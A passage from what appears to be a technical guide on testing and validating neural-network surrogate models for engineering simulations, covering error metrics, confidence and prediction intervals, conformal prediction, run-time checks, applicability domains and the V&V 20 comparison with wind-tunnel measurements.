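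On HiLiftAeroML, the collection of airliner simulations, Ashton and colleagues report a drag R² of 0.997 for GeoTransolver both on test cases at 12 degrees and on a random test set that covers all ten angles. The RMSE is 13.6 counts at 12 degrees and 75.2 counts on the random set. The same R² permits a much larger error on the random set because drag varies far more across ten angles than at one, with a standard deviation of about 1,400 counts compared with about 250. Transolver has a lower R² at 12 degrees than on the random set (0.966 compared with 0.997), even though its error is also lower (50 counts compared with 78).

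Sharpe and colleagues advise against ranking AeroZoo's bodies by force. The bodies' force coefficients span a factor of about 100, so a crude surrogate could put most of them in the right order.

### Choices that change the score

Developers who score fields have to decide how to combine millions of values. If one test case has a million mesh points and an error of 10%, and another has four million points and an error of 2%, the average over the two cases is 6%. Pooling all the points before taking the ratio gives about 4.8% if the pressures are similar in size, because the case with the larger mesh counts four times as much. Ashton and colleagues average over cases, so every combination of flap setting and angle counts once.

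Within a case, they weight surface points by area but give every point in the surrounding air the same weight. They argue that weighting by cell volume would let a few huge cells far from the aircraft dominate the score. Sharpe and colleagues weight by volume because equal weights favour the thin layers of air near a surface, where the mesh is finest. Both arguments are reasonable, but scores from the two benchmarks are not comparable.

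To limit the influence of distant air on the score, Sharpe and colleagues also measure error within one reference length of the body. In one aircraft test case, GeoTransolver's velocity error in that region was 10% of the inlet speed, better than the 15% from assuming uniform flow. Over the whole enclosure, its error was 5.6%, worse than the 4.7% for uniform flow, because its predictions drifted in the outer air, which made up 93% of the volume.

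Engineers who need a force should measure the surrogate's error in that force, because errors in the pressure field can cancel or add up. Suppose air pressure pushes a car backwards with 1,000 N at the front and forwards with 700 N at the rear, for a drag of 300 N. If a surrogate makes both forces 1% too large, the drag is also 1% too large. If it makes the front force 1% too large and the rear force 1% too small, the drag is 317 N, nearly 6% too large. On airliner flap settings missing from the training data, Transolver's pressure error was 22% larger than GeoTransolver's, but its drag RMSE was 3% smaller. Each network was trained only once, so the small difference in drag may be due to chance.

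Percentage errors can become very large when the true value is close to zero. The force coefficient is smaller than 0.05 in 21% of the AeroZoo cases that contain a body. Sharpe and colleagues therefore divide each force error by the true coefficient or by 0.05, whichever is larger. This floor stops a few nearly force-free bodies from dominating the average, but it can hide large relative errors. When they refined the mesh next to a flat plate, the drag changed by 44% of its refined value, but by only 6.9% of the floor. Engineers who design slender, low-drag bodies would need a lower floor.

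The relative error in pressure depends on which pressure is taken as zero. On HiLiftAeroML's random test set, GeoTransolver's surface-pressure error averaged 87 Pa. This is 4.5% relative to the pressure differences that the aircraft creates, but it would be less than 0.1% relative to absolute pressure, which is about 100,000 Pa.

The choice of weighting and normalization can determine whether a network appears to work at all. Sharpe and colleagues gave one version of Transolver the overall direction of the flow and compared its pressure predictions with a guess of zero, the outlet pressure, everywhere. When they weighted by volume and divided by a fixed pressure scale for each case, the network's error was a third lower than that of the zero guess. When they used equal weights and divided by the size of the true pressure field, as most machine-learning papers do, the network's error was 42%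 higher.

### Errors with a dangerous direction

The measures above treat overprediction and underprediction alike, which is wrong for many engineering decisions. The Airbus surrogate described earlier predicts reserve factors, which run from 0 for an extreme risk of failure to 5 for a very low one. If a prediction is too low, engineers may add strength that the panel doesn't need. If it is too high, they may approve a panel that is close to failing. For one type of failure, Lacasa and colleagues found an R² of 0.999 on about a million test points, but R² does not measure how often the network's predictions were too high.

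They therefore kept the sign of each error, calculated as the true value minus the predicted one, so a negative error means the network overstated the margin. The 5th percentile of these errors was −0.043. In a test set of a million points, the network therefore overstated the margin by at least 0.043 on about 50,000. Very large errors were more common than they would be in a normal distribution, and some of them were dangerous overestimates. The errors also varied more at a few positions around the fuselage. They were smaller, however, for low reserve factors, where accuracy matters most.

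An average signed error, or bias, does not solve the problem by itself, because large errors in opposite directions cancel. The two parts combine as

RMSE² = bias² + (standard deviation of the errors)²

A surrogate with an RMSE of 5 counts and a bias of 4 counts has a scatter of 3 counts, so subtracting 4 counts from every prediction would reduce its RMSE to 3 counts. The team should estimate that correction from the tuning data, not the test data.

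The simplest way to account for the direction of errors is to report the share of cases that exceed the tolerance on the dangerous side, and the worst of them. A team can also use a score that gives more weight to dangerous errors, for example by counting each unit of overstated margin ten times as heavily as a unit of understated margin. Jakeman and colleagues recommend considering asymmetric measures of this kind for training when the surrogate has to capture large events, because squared error weights errors in both directions equally.

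Nuclear engineers long biased their simulations towards safety by deliberately using unfavourable inputs, so that they would not underpredict quantities such as the peak temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel. According to Wu, Kozlowski and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Uncertainty Quantification using the Modular Bayesian Approach based on Gaussian Process*, this made the simulations considerably less accurate and hurt the economics of nuclear power.

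### How certain the score is

A few test cases can account for much of a model's mean error. GeoTransolver's surface-pressure error on HiLiftAeroML's random test set had a mean of 4.5%, a median of 3.3% and a maximum of 45%. The worst case, one flap setting at 14 degrees, was also the worst for Transolver, so the flow was probably hard to predict. In AeroZoo, Sharpe and colleagues found that five of the 515 test cases contributed nearly half of ISLA's mean pressure error. The mean was 0.196 with those cases and 0.109 without, in units of the flow's dynamic pressure (half the density times the speed squared).

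The bootstrap estimates how much a score would change with a different sample of cases:

1. From the n test errors, draw n at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate the score from this resample.
3. Repeat thousands of times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as a 95% confidence interval.

For ISLA's pressure error, step 1 would pick each of the five bad cases once on average, but 95% of resamples would contain between one and ten bad cases, counting repeats. Each one adds about 0.018 to the mean, so the interval would run from roughly 0.13 to 0.28. The standard deviation between training runs was only 0.008. Repeating the training therefore gives very little information about how much this score depends on the choice of test cases.

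Most and colleagues applied the bootstrap to 100 cross-validation errors, with 100,000 resamples. The results for RMSE were nearly symmetrical, but those for R² were skewed, so they took the interval directly from the percentiles instead of assuming a normal distribution. Because they kept the variation of the true values fixed in every resample, their interval for R² leaves out the uncertainty in that variation, which can be substantial in a small test set.

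The bootstrap assumes that the errors are independent and come from the same distribution. When test cases come in groups, such as ten angles for each flap setting, the team should resample whole groups. When it compares two surrogates on the same cases, it should resample the differences between their errors, because a hard case usually raises both errors. The bootstrap can't produce an error larger than the worst one observed, so it is of little use for estimating the maximum error.

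An interval around a biased error estimate does not correct the bias, because the interval is centred in the wrong place. Most and colleagues report that leave-one-out cross-validation can greatly overestimate errors on small training sets, but can also be too optimistic.

### How many cases support a claim

Engineers often want to know how frequently the surrogate will miss its tolerance, rather than its average error. Suppose that in use a share p of cases would fall outside the tolerance. The chance that n independent test cases all fall inside it is

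(1 − p)ⁿ

A surrogate with a failure rate of 5% has a 4.8% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of passing all 59 held-out cases, and one with a higher failure rate has a smaller chance. If a surrogate does pass them all, the team can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of cases are within tolerance. Claiming 99% of cases with the same confidence takes 299 passes with no failures, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just below 5%.

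The team can allow some failures if it fixes the number in advance and runs more cases:

| Failures allowed | Cases needed for "95% within tolerance" | Cases needed for "99% within tolerance" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

These figures are for 95% confidence. They don't depend on the number of inputs, the type of surrogate or the distribution of the errors. Fewer cases support a weaker claim. For example, 25 passes out of 25 support only "89% within tolerance".

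The calculation assumes that the team fixed the tolerance and the model before the test, and that it drew the cases at random and independently from the conditions of use. Test points placed deliberately in the gaps between training cases do not meet the second assumption. Related cases also do not count separately. In HiLiftAeroML's grouped test set, for example, a team could count each of the 36 flap settings as a pass only if the surrogate is within tolerance at all ten angles. Passing all 36 would then support the claim that the surrogate is within tolerance at every angle for 92% of settings.

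A surrogate that meets "95% within tolerance" could also be wrong by any amount on the other 5%, and the 59 cases might include none of those failures. If a single large error would be dangerous, the team needs other protection, such as running the reference simulation on the final design.

### Comparing with simpler alternatives

Whether an error of 8% is useful depends on how accurate an engineer could be without the surrogate. AeroZoo's standard comparison is uniform flow, which assumes that the air everywhere moves at the average inlet velocity. The mean velocity error of this guess ranges from 4.1% to 158.6% of the inlet speed across the eight types of enclosure, so a network with an error of 8% could be far more accurate than the guess in one type and less accurate in another.

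Sharpe and colleagues combine four errors into one score by dividing each by the error for uniform flow and taking the geometric mean. For ISLA, the four are velocity and pressure over the whole enclosure and near the body:

| Error | ISLA | Uniform flow | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity, whole enclosure | 0.082 | 0.440 | 0.186 |
| Velocity, near the body | 0.112 | 0.442 | 0.253 |
| Pressure, whole enclosure | 0.196 | 1.809 | 0.108 |
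| Pressure, near the body | 0.214 | 2.014 | 0.106 |

The geometric mean of the ratios is 0.153, where 1 would mean no better than uniform flow. The mean can be low even if the network is worse than uniform flow in some cases, so Sharpe and colleagues also recommend reporting the share of cases in which the network has the lower velocity error. That share is 98% for ISLA and 86% for GeoTransolver.

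R² compares a model's squared error with that of always predicting the average of the test cases, which is often too easy to beat. The published drag scores for HiLiftAeroML imply that drag varies between flap settings by a standard deviation of roughly 200 counts at 4 degrees, 250 at 12 and 520 at 22. A table that listed the average drag at each angle and ignored the flaps would therefore have an RMSE of around 350 counts. Because the standard deviation of drag over all the angles is about 1,400 counts, this table would have an R² above 0.9. GeoTransolver's error of 75 counts is much lower, but an engineer choosing flap settings should compare it with 350 counts rather than 1,400.

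Developers should also try a simple learned model, such as a linear fit or a Gaussian process. HiLiftAeroML describes each shape with only eight numbers, so a Gaussian process might predict lift and drag well from those numbers and the angle of attack. In that case, a large network would be worth training only if engineers also needed the pressure and velocity fields.

A comparison between two networks is fair only if both received similar tuning. Sharpe and colleagues tried six combinations of learning rate and schedule for each of their main networks. Ashton and colleagues matched the sizes of their two networks but tuned neither for the dataset, and they warn that the results do not show each design's best performance.

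The hardest comparison is with a conventional solver. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations* (2024), Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim reviewed papers that used machine learning to solve fluid flow equations. They judged that 79% of the 76 papers claiming to outperform a standard numerical method had used a weak baseline.

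A speed comparison is weak if the conventional solver is slow, or if it runs far more accurately than the surrogate. Suppose a simulation takes five hours on a fine mesh, and a surrogate takes one second with an error of 5%. The surrogate seems 18,000 times faster. But if the same solver takes six minutes on a coarse mesh with an error of 3%, the surrogate is at most 360 times faster in a fair comparison. The comparison also has to count the simulations used to produce the training data. A team that ran 500 simulations to build a surrogate and then needed only 300 predictions would have saved time by running the solver directly.

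For problems that a conventional solver handles quickly, such as Dovelos's heart electrode, there may be almost nothing to gain.

### Setting the threshold before the test

Jakeman and colleagues describe acceptance as a subjective judgement that the people who rely on the model should make together, based on its purpose. The judgement still needs a numerical threshold, which the team can work out from the decision the model will inform.

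Suppose a metal bracket breaks at a stress of 250 megapascals (MPa), and a team wants to approve any bracket with a predicted stress below 220 MPa. The 30 MPa margin has to cover the errors of both the simulation and the surrogate, which are dangerous when they underpredict the stress. Earlier physical tests suggest that the simulation underpredicts the stress by more than 18 MPa in only 5% of brackets.

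If the two errors could reach their limits together, the surrogate may underpredict the simulation by at most 30 − 18 = 12 MPa. If they are independent, roughly normal and unbiased, the squares of their limits add, so the surrogate may underpredict by up to √(30² − 18²) = 24 MPa. The team can then draw 59 brackets at random from the intended range and accept the surrogate if it underpredicts none of them by more than the limit. The team can set a looser limit for overprediction because it only makes brackets heavier.

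The same accuracy requirement can correspond to very different values of R². Under the assumptions that give the 24 MPa limit, the surrogate's RMSE must be about 14.6 MPa or less. That requires an R² of at least 0.94 if the standard deviation of stress across brackets is 60 MPa, but only 0.47 if it is 20 MPa.

For this reason, rules of thumb such as "accept the surrogate if Q² is above 0.7" are poor substitutes for a threshold based on the decision. A Q² of 0.7 means an RMSE of 55% of the output's spread. This may be adequate for a first look at which inputs matter most, as long as the team remembers that 30% of the variation is unexplained. The 0.7 threshold would be too lenient for the brackets with the wide spread and needlessly strict for those with the narrow one. The table of average drag at each angle would also pass easily, despite containing no information about the flaps. A surrogate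 with a high Q² over the whole range can still have large errors near the best designs, where a design search needs accuracy most.

A threshold can also be stricter than the reference simulations justify. When Sharpe and colleagues refined the mesh for eight of their flows, the force on the body changed by a median of 3.7%. Refining only the layer of cells next to the surface changed the force by a median of 6.9%. A 1% limit on such forces would therefore be too strict.

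## Prediction intervals and the limits of the trained range

An engineer usually has to decide how far to trust a prediction for one new design, and the average error over a test set doesn't show how large the error on that design will be. GeoTransolver's worst surface-pressure error on HiLiftAeroML was ten times its average. Ranftl, Rolf and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics*, argue that single deterministic predictions are no longer sufficient when models inform safety-critical decisions.

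A prediction interval gives a range for each case, such as a drag coefficient of 0.300 ± 0.004 for a car, and a nominal level, such as 95%. Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside their intervals. If the true values come from a simulation, intervals with 95% coverage could still miss the drag of the physical cars every time.

### How to make an interval

A Gaussian process treats the outputs at different inputs as correlated, with a correlation that fades as the inputs move apart. For a new input, it gives a mean μ and a variance σ²:

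μ = kᵀK⁻¹y

σ² = k₀ − kᵀK⁻¹k

Here y contains the training outputs (shifted to average zero), K contains the covariances between training cases, k contains the covariances between the new case and each training case, and k₀ is the variance before any data. With one noise-free training case and k₀ = 1, the prediction for a new case has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.81) = 0.44 if the two cases have a correlation of 0.9. The standard deviation rises to 0.87 at a correlation of 0.5, and to 1 far from the training case, where the correlation is near zero.

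The training outputs affect the variance only through the covariance settings, which developers fit to those outputs. If the settings describe a smooth response, the interval can stay narrow right up to the angle where a wing stalls. Far from the data, the variance levels off at k₀, so the interval stops widening even if the true error keeps growing.

An ordinary neural network supplies no variance, so developers often train several from different random starting weights and use the spread of their predictions to estimate it. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network, which makes the same prediction many times with a different random selection of its internal signals switched off each time, again using the spread as the estimate. Both estimates are noisy. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, put the sampling error of the standard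 deviation at about 35% for five networks and 16% for 20 dropout runs.

These methods assume that the predictions disagree where they are wrong. But the networks in an ensemble share their training data and design, so they can also share mistakes. If network j's error is b + eⱼ, where b is common to all the networks, the spread measures only the eⱼ. When b is 3% and the eⱼ have a standard deviation of 1%, the average of five networks has a typical error of √(3² + 1²/5) ≈ 3.03%, but the spread is only about 1%.

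Bayesian neural networks, which replace each fixed weight with a probability distribution, have the same gap. Singh, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning inadequacy of Bayesian neural operators for PDE-constrained inference and design* that errors caused by a network's design or imperfect training can persist as the training set grows, even though the uncertainty in the weights shrinks.

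### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the width of the interval from errors the surrogate has actually made, so it does not need the errors to follow any particular distribution. It requires calibration cases, which played no part in training or tuning and are separate from the final test set. The simplest version has five steps:

1. Freeze the surrogate and choose a nominal level, such as 80%.
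2. Calculate its absolute error on each of the n calibration cases.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. Take the error in position m = (n + 1) × 0.80, rounded up. Call it q.
5. Report each new prediction as ŷ ± q.

Suppose a drag surrogate's absolute errors on nine calibration cars are 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 14, 18 and 25 counts. For an 80% interval, m = 8 and q is the eighth-smallest error, 18 counts, so a predicted drag coefficient of 0.3000 gives an interval from 0.2982 to 0.3018. If a tenth car comes from the same mix, its error is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all ten, so it has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight. A 90% interval would use the largest error, 25 counts. A 95% interval would need a tenth calibration error, but there are only nine. At least 19 calibration cases are needed for that level.

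This version gives every car an interval of the same width. To give harder cases wider intervals, developers divide each calibration error by the surrogate's σ for that case before sorting, then multiply the resulting q by σ for the new case.

The 80% is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, show that the coverage of a single surrogate follows a beta distribution with parameters m and n + 1 − m. For the nine cars, there is a 44% chance that coverage is below 80% and a 7% chance that it is below 60%. Even with 100 calibration cases and a 90% target, nearly half of all teams would have coverage below 90%, and about a tenth would have coverage below 86%.

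One proposal is to set the interval's half-width to the mth smallest error on held-out cases, with m chosen so that coverage reaches a minimum with a stated confidence. To be 95% sure of at least 90% coverage from 100 cases, a team would take the 96th smallest error instead of the 91st, which gives 90% coverage only on average. With 59 cases, the largest error gives at least 95% coverage with 95% confidence, for the same reason that 59 passes in 59 tests support a pass rate of at least 95% with that confidence.

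The coverage guarantee of conformal prediction requires exchangeability, meaning that the new case could equally well have been one of the calibration cases. Calibrating on fastback cars therefore gives no guarantee for estate cars. A design chosen by an optimiser also breaks the condition. Variants that reuse the training data to save simulations also require that the order of the training cases not affect the model, which *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) describes as treating the data symmetrically.

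### Testing intervals on held-out cases

The basic test is to count the held-out cases whose true value falls inside the interval and compare the proportion with the nominal level. For a normal distribution, an interval of one standard deviation either side of the mean should cover 68.3% of cases, and two standard deviations should cover 95.4%.

Liu and Zhao (2026), in *When Candidate Pools Miss Active Constraints*, ran this test on a Gaussian process that predicts the magnetic field below a coil from seven of its dimensions. They held out 50 of 250 simulations, trained on up to 200 others, and averaged the results over five random splits. With 200 training cases, one-standard-deviation intervals covered 73.6% of the held-out cases and two-standard-deviation intervals covered 90.8%. Although the surrogate's R² was 0.9996, twice as many cases as expected fell outside the two-standard-deviation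 intervals.

Coverage above nominal at one standard deviation and below it at two suggests that most errors were small and a few were much larger. The excess at one standard deviation could be chance with so few cases, but if it is real, no single scale factor can correct both figures. With only 25 training cases, the two-standard-deviation coverage fell to 77.6%, and the typical error was six times larger. One likely reason is that the variance formula treats the covariance settings as exact, although 25 cases can't determine nine of them well.

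More data does not guarantee good coverage either. Li and colleagues trained a fusion-plasma surrogate on up to 70% of 3,869 plasma states. Its nominal 95.4% intervals covered 86.0% of test values for the simpler physics model and 73.6% for the other. Li and colleagues left out the noise term that a Gaussian process fits to leftover scatter, whereas Liu and Zhao included it, so the two studies are not directly comparable.

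Interval widths should be reported with coverage, because a wide enough interval covers everything and coverage alone doesn't show whether intervals are wider where errors are larger. For a network that predicts the flow around airfoils, Jabbary and Ghanavati (2026), in *NeuroForge*, made conformal intervals for pressure in two ways, with a coverage target of 90%. Dropout gave a spread so close to zero that the conformal step had to multiply it by more than a billion, which made the intervals nearly the same width everywhere. Their coverage was 90.2%. An ensemble of five networks needed a multiplier of 2.35 and covered 91.5%, with wider intervals where the error was larger.

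The test should also report coverage by region. If 80% of the cases are at low angles with 98% coverage and 20% are at high angles with 60%, overall coverage is 90.4%, which looks acceptable. A team can calibrate each region separately, but each region then needs its own calibration cases, at least nine for a 90% interval. Measured coverage is also uncertain. For example, 90 hits out of 100 independent cases are consistent with a true coverage between about 82% and 95%.

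Calculating an interval for drag from a predicted pressure field requires accounting for how errors at different points are related. Neighbouring points tend to be wrong in the same direction, so their errors add up where independent errors would mostly cancel. Tangsali and colleagues used an ensemble of networks to calculate the uncertainty in a car's drag in two ways. The uncertainty was 15 to 22 times larger when they converted each network's complete field to drag and took the spread of the results than when they treated the points as independent. Neither method reliably identified the cars with the largest drag errors, partly because a bias shared by all the networks doesn't show up in the spread.

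### When errors grow faster than intervals

Tangsali and colleagues trained versions of GeoTransolver on 3,252 fastback cars, which have a sloping rear. They tested them on 100 new fastbacks, 100 notchbacks (with a stepped boot) and 100 estatebacks (with an upright rear). One version ended in a Gaussian process, one used dropout and one was an ensemble of five. They also used 100 further fastbacks to find a factor that rescales each method's standard deviations to match its errors. These are the coverages of nominal 95% intervals, averaged over pressure and three components of friction:

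| Method | Fastback, raw | Fastback, rescaled | Notchback, rescaled | Estateback, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 90.0% | 94.9% | 92.7% | 91.1% |
| Dropout | 51.1% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 92.9% |
| Ensemble | 68.1% | 95.4% | 94.7% | 94.7% |

Before rescaling, dropout and the ensemble gave intervals that were far too narrow. After rescaling, all three methods were accurate on fastbacks. The ensemble also appeared to stay accurate on the other body styles when coverage was averaged over pressure and friction, but its pressure intervals had a problem. From fastbacks to estatebacks, its pressure error grew by 35% while its spread grew by only 11%. The friction errors changed much less, which kept the average coverage up.

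The mismatch was worse on a collection of simulated airfoils. Tangsali and colleagues trained on angles of attack between about −2.5 and 12.5 degrees and tested up to 2.5 degrees beyond either end. Inside the range, the errors were close to the predicted standard deviations even before rescaling. Outside it, after rescaling, the typical error was 4.7 times the predicted standard deviation for the Gaussian process and 2.0 times for dropout. The dropout network's ratio is lower partly because the network was already inaccurate inside the range.

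Much larger shifts can make the predictions useless. *From Theory to Application* (2025) tested three neural operators on inputs from a distribution far from the training one. All three had errors above 100% for a simple diffusion equation and above 50% for the stretching of a rubber-like solid.

Intervals can fail inside the sampled range too. Tangsali and colleagues also trained networks on 135 simulated car crashes in which the thickness of 33 components varied by up to 20%. On seven held-out crashes, the rescaled Gaussian process intervals covered 93.3% of displacements at points around the driver and passenger. In two of the seven, the structure rebounded strongly and the Gaussian process's errors were 3.5 times those in the other five, but its intervals were no wider. The dropout intervals were narrower for those two crashes than for the other five. All seven designs lay within the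 sampled thicknesses, so checking whether the inputs were in range would not have caught these two.

### Run-time checks

A run-time check gives each new prediction a warning score without running the reference simulation. Three kinds are common.

**Distance to the training data.** The program can measure how far a new input lies from its nearest training cases, or use the variance of a Gaussian process. A geometric distance counts all input variables equally unless someone weights them. A network can learn its own measure of distance, but it may place an unfamiliar shape close to familiar ones, and the program then gives no warning.

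The program computes physical residuals by putting the predicted flow into the governing equations and measuring how far they are from balancing. A large residual shows that something is wrong, but a small one is only weak evidence that the prediction is right, since a smooth, nearly uniform flow can almost satisfy the equations away from the body and still be wrong. Even the reference flow may have a residual above zero, as in the mass check on the cylinder flow.

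**Ensemble disagreement.** This is the spread described above, and it misses shared errors.

Developers test a check by applying it to held-out cases from inside the trained range and to cases chosen from outside it, then comparing its scores with the true errors. Rank correlation measures how consistently higher scores go with larger errors. The AUROC measures how well the scores separate two groups, such as bad and good predictions. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so a value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

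Jabbary and Ghanavati tested how well residuals track error on 200 airfoil flows. The rank correlation between a flow's average residual and its error was 0.61 for Transolver and ranged from 0.40 to 0.85 across three types of network. For the weakest type, the correlation fell to 0.31 on unfamiliar angles of attack. Residuals were much less useful for locating errors within a flow, where the point-by-point correlation was about 0.22.

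Combining the residual with ensemble disagreement gave an AUROC of 0.905 for finding the tenth of cases with the largest errors. If the scores for these cases and the rest were normally distributed with equal spread, flagging the top tenth would catch only about 56% of the worst cases. Sending the flagged tenth back to the solver still achieved 91% of the error reduction possible with perfect knowledge of the errors, compared with 67% for the residual alone, so the missed cases were probably the less extreme ones.

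Detecting an unfamiliar input is different from detecting a large error. Tangsali and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.88 for the ensemble, 0.72 for the Gaussian process and 0.65 for dropout in telling estatebacks from fastbacks. For notchbacks, all three were close to 0.5, which is chance level. Errors on notchbacks were only slightly higher than on fastbacks, so failing to detect them mattered little. On the airfoils outside the trained angles, the AUROC was 0.91 for the distance-based part of the Gaussian process variance and 0.77 for dropout.

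A low residual is also a poor target for improving a prediction. When Jabbary and Ghanavati corrected one network's flows in three steps, the squared velocity error fell by 42% while the residual rose almost fivefold. For some equations, a program can convert the residual into an estimate of the error itself. Singh and colleagues do this by solving a linear approximation of the equations around the prediction û:

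R′(û) e = −R(û)

Here R(û) is the residual, R′ is its derivative and e is the estimated correction. For the equation u² − 2 = 0 and a prediction of 1.5, the residual is 0.25 and its derivative is 3, so the estimated correction is −0.083. The true correction is −0.086. Under smoothness conditions, the error in the estimate is at most proportional to the square of the surrogate's error, so the estimate is most reliable when the prediction is already nearly right. Singh and colleagues calculate these estimates at extra inputs before release and train a Gaussian process on them. The Gaussian process then corrects new predictions and widens their intervals without further solving.

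### Stating the applicability domain

Minimum and maximum input values are rarely enough to define the applicability domain. Li and colleagues requested 7,992 plasma states, but only 3,869 completed every stage of the workflow. Most of the rest were lost while the software was constructing them, especially at steep pressure gradients, high currents and narrow widths of the plasma's edge layer. A domain defined by the requested ranges would therefore include large regions with few or no training cases.

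A useful statement records the gaps, the conditions that never varied and the evidence. For an invented surrogate of a wing with one flap, it might read:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Output | Drag coefficient |
| Inputs covered | Angle of attack 0 to 12 degrees, flap angle 0 to 30 degrees, Reynolds number 1 to 3 million |
| Gaps | No cases above 10 degrees with the flap above 25, where simulations failed |
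| Fixed conditions | One wing section, smooth surface, one solver and turbulence model |
| Evidence | 59 random held-out cases: largest error 9 counts, 95% intervals covered 56 |
| Run-time limits | Warn if the nearest training case or the ensemble spread exceeds a stated limit |
| Outside the domain | Run the reference simulation |

Developers should set the warning limits on the calibration cases, then use the test cases to report how many good predictions the limits reject and how many bad ones they miss.

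The software should check these limits automatically. When a query falls outside them, the safest response is to withhold the prediction and send the case to the solver. The software should not silently move the input to the nearest allowed value, because the engineer would then receive the drag of a different wing. If an engineer needs a rough figure to explore an idea, the software can return one with a clear warning and no interval, since the coverage test does not apply outside the limits.

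Each new simulation can also help extend the domain. *Data-Efficient Neural Operator Training via Physics-Based Active Learning* (2026) uses the residual to choose which simulations to add to the training set. After retraining, the team has to recalibrate the intervals on cases the new model was not trained on, and test the model across the enlarged domain before relying on it there.

Teams should also run the reference simulation on a small random sample of the queries that raise no warning. The two crashes with large errors but ordinary prediction intervals would have reached an engineer without a warning, and only such a sample would show how often that happens in use.

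## Comparing the surrogate with physical measurements

A surrogate that matched its reference simulations perfectly would reproduce all their errors, and testing it on held-out simulations would not reveal them. In *A Data Fusion Framework for Grounding Aerospace Surrogate Model*, Kulkarni, Vemula and colleagues (2026) trained GeoTransolver on 2,300 simulations of the NASA Common Research Model, a standard airliner shape, flying at 0.70 to 0.85 times the speed of sound. The surrogate's R² against the simulations was above 0.99 for lift, drag and pitching moment (the tendency of the nose to tip up or down). Its surface pressures still differed from wind-tunnel measurements, particularly around the shock wave on the wing, and more training on the same simulations could not have fixed this.

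The gap also appears in systems other than aircraft. For *RealPDEBench*, Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 736 measured and simulated runs of five systems, including flow past cylinders in a water tunnel and a flame burning ammonia and methane. They found significant differences between the measurements and the simulations, even though each pair had the same settings.

### The V&V 20 procedure

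The usual way to measure such a gap comes from ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009), known as V&V 20. In *An Overview of ASME V&V 20*, Coleman, who chaired the committee that wrote the standard, traces it to a US Navy research programme that ran from 1996 to 2000. The Navy tested ship models in three towing tanks to find out whether it could rely on research codes to design ships.

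The procedure compares one number at one test condition, called a validation point. Let S be the simulation's result and D the measured value. The comparison error is

E = S − D

Both values contain errors. The simulation has an error from its equations (δ_model), one from solving them approximately (δ_num) and one from imprecisely known inputs (δ_input). The measurement has an error δ_D. Therefore

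E = δ_model + δ_num + δ_input − δ_D

Engineers want δ_model, the error of the physical model. They don't know the other three errors, but they can estimate a standard uncertainty u for each, which is roughly the standard deviation of the errors that could have occurred. If the errors are independent, the validation uncertainty is

u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

and δ_model lies in the interval E ± k·u_val. For normally distributed errors, k = 2 gives about 95% confidence.

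The numerical term comes from a grid study, often through the GCI. The experimental term comes from an analysis of the instruments and the test. For the input term, engineers estimate how strongly the result responds to each uncertain input xᵢ and combine the effects:

u_input² = Σ (∂S/∂xᵢ · uᵢ)²

They can also draw the inputs at random many times and look at the spread of results. With a surrogate, this takes seconds.

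If S comes from a surrogate, its own error δ_surr joins the sum, and the validation uncertainty becomes

u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D² + u_surr²)

The invented car from the first section has a true drag coefficient of 0.300, and the surrogate predicts 0.293. A wind tunnel measures 0.302, so E is −0.009. If each of the four uncertainties is 0.002, u_val is 0.004 and the 95% interval for δ_model runs from −0.017 to −0.001. The equations therefore underpredict the drag, probably by a modest amount. The true δ_model was −0.012, which is inside the interval.

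An engineer who will use the surrogate often cares more about its total error, S − T, where T is the true drag. Since D = T + δ_D, the total error equals E + δ_D, and its interval is E ± 2u_D, or −0.013 to −0.005. This interval leaves out the numerical, input and surrogate uncertainties because E already contains those errors. The larger u_val is needed only to judge whether the equations are wrong. The interval E ± 2u_D applies only at the validation point, since the numerical, input and surrogate errors may differ elsewhere.

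### Reading the result

If E is much larger than u_val, the error of the physical model is probably close to E. If E is smaller than u_val, the comparison can't separate the physical model's error from the other errors. In a training example from ASME (2026), the model predicts that a projectile will travel 86.61 m and the measured distance is 80.26 m, so E is 6.35 m. The standard uncertainties are 6.52 m for the model and 2.01 m for the measurement, which combine to give a u_val of 6.82 m. The 95% interval for the model's error therefore runs from −7.3 to 20.0 m. ASME (2026) describes the 6.35 m as model bias, but with uncertainties this large the equations could equally well be right.

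A small E relative to u_val is therefore weak evidence that the surrogate is accurate, because a coarse mesh and an imprecise experiment can produce the same result by increasing u_val. Eça, Dowding and Roache (2022) stress in *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard* that the procedure estimates the model's error and is not a pass/fail test. Whether that error is acceptable depends on the decision the model is used for, so it requires a separate threshold.

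The procedure also assumes that the simulation uses the shape, speed and surroundings that the experiment actually had. Otherwise, E includes the effect of any mismatch.

### A neural network for the NACA 0012 airfoil

Kirsch and colleagues applied the whole procedure to a surrogate for the NACA 0012, a symmetrical wing section that NASA recommends for testing turbulence models because good measurements of it exist. The network predicted the lift and drag coefficients from the Reynolds number and the angle of attack.

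The simulations covered angles from −10 to 10 degrees at Reynolds numbers of 2, 6 and 8.95 million. The researchers compared the results with wind-tunnel data for angles from −4 to 10 degrees, taken from a 1988 NASA report by Charles Ladson. The report also has data at a Reynolds number of 4 million, where the researchers ran no simulations, so the network had to interpolate and they could check it only against the wind-tunnel data.

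Their 100 training runs gave three to seven predictions at each angle, and they took the average as the surrogate's answer. The uncertainties came from four different places:

| Term | How the researchers obtained it | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | GCI from three meshes of 0.24 to 3.84 million cells; interpolated at 4 million | Mostly below 0.001 for drag and 0.01 for lift |
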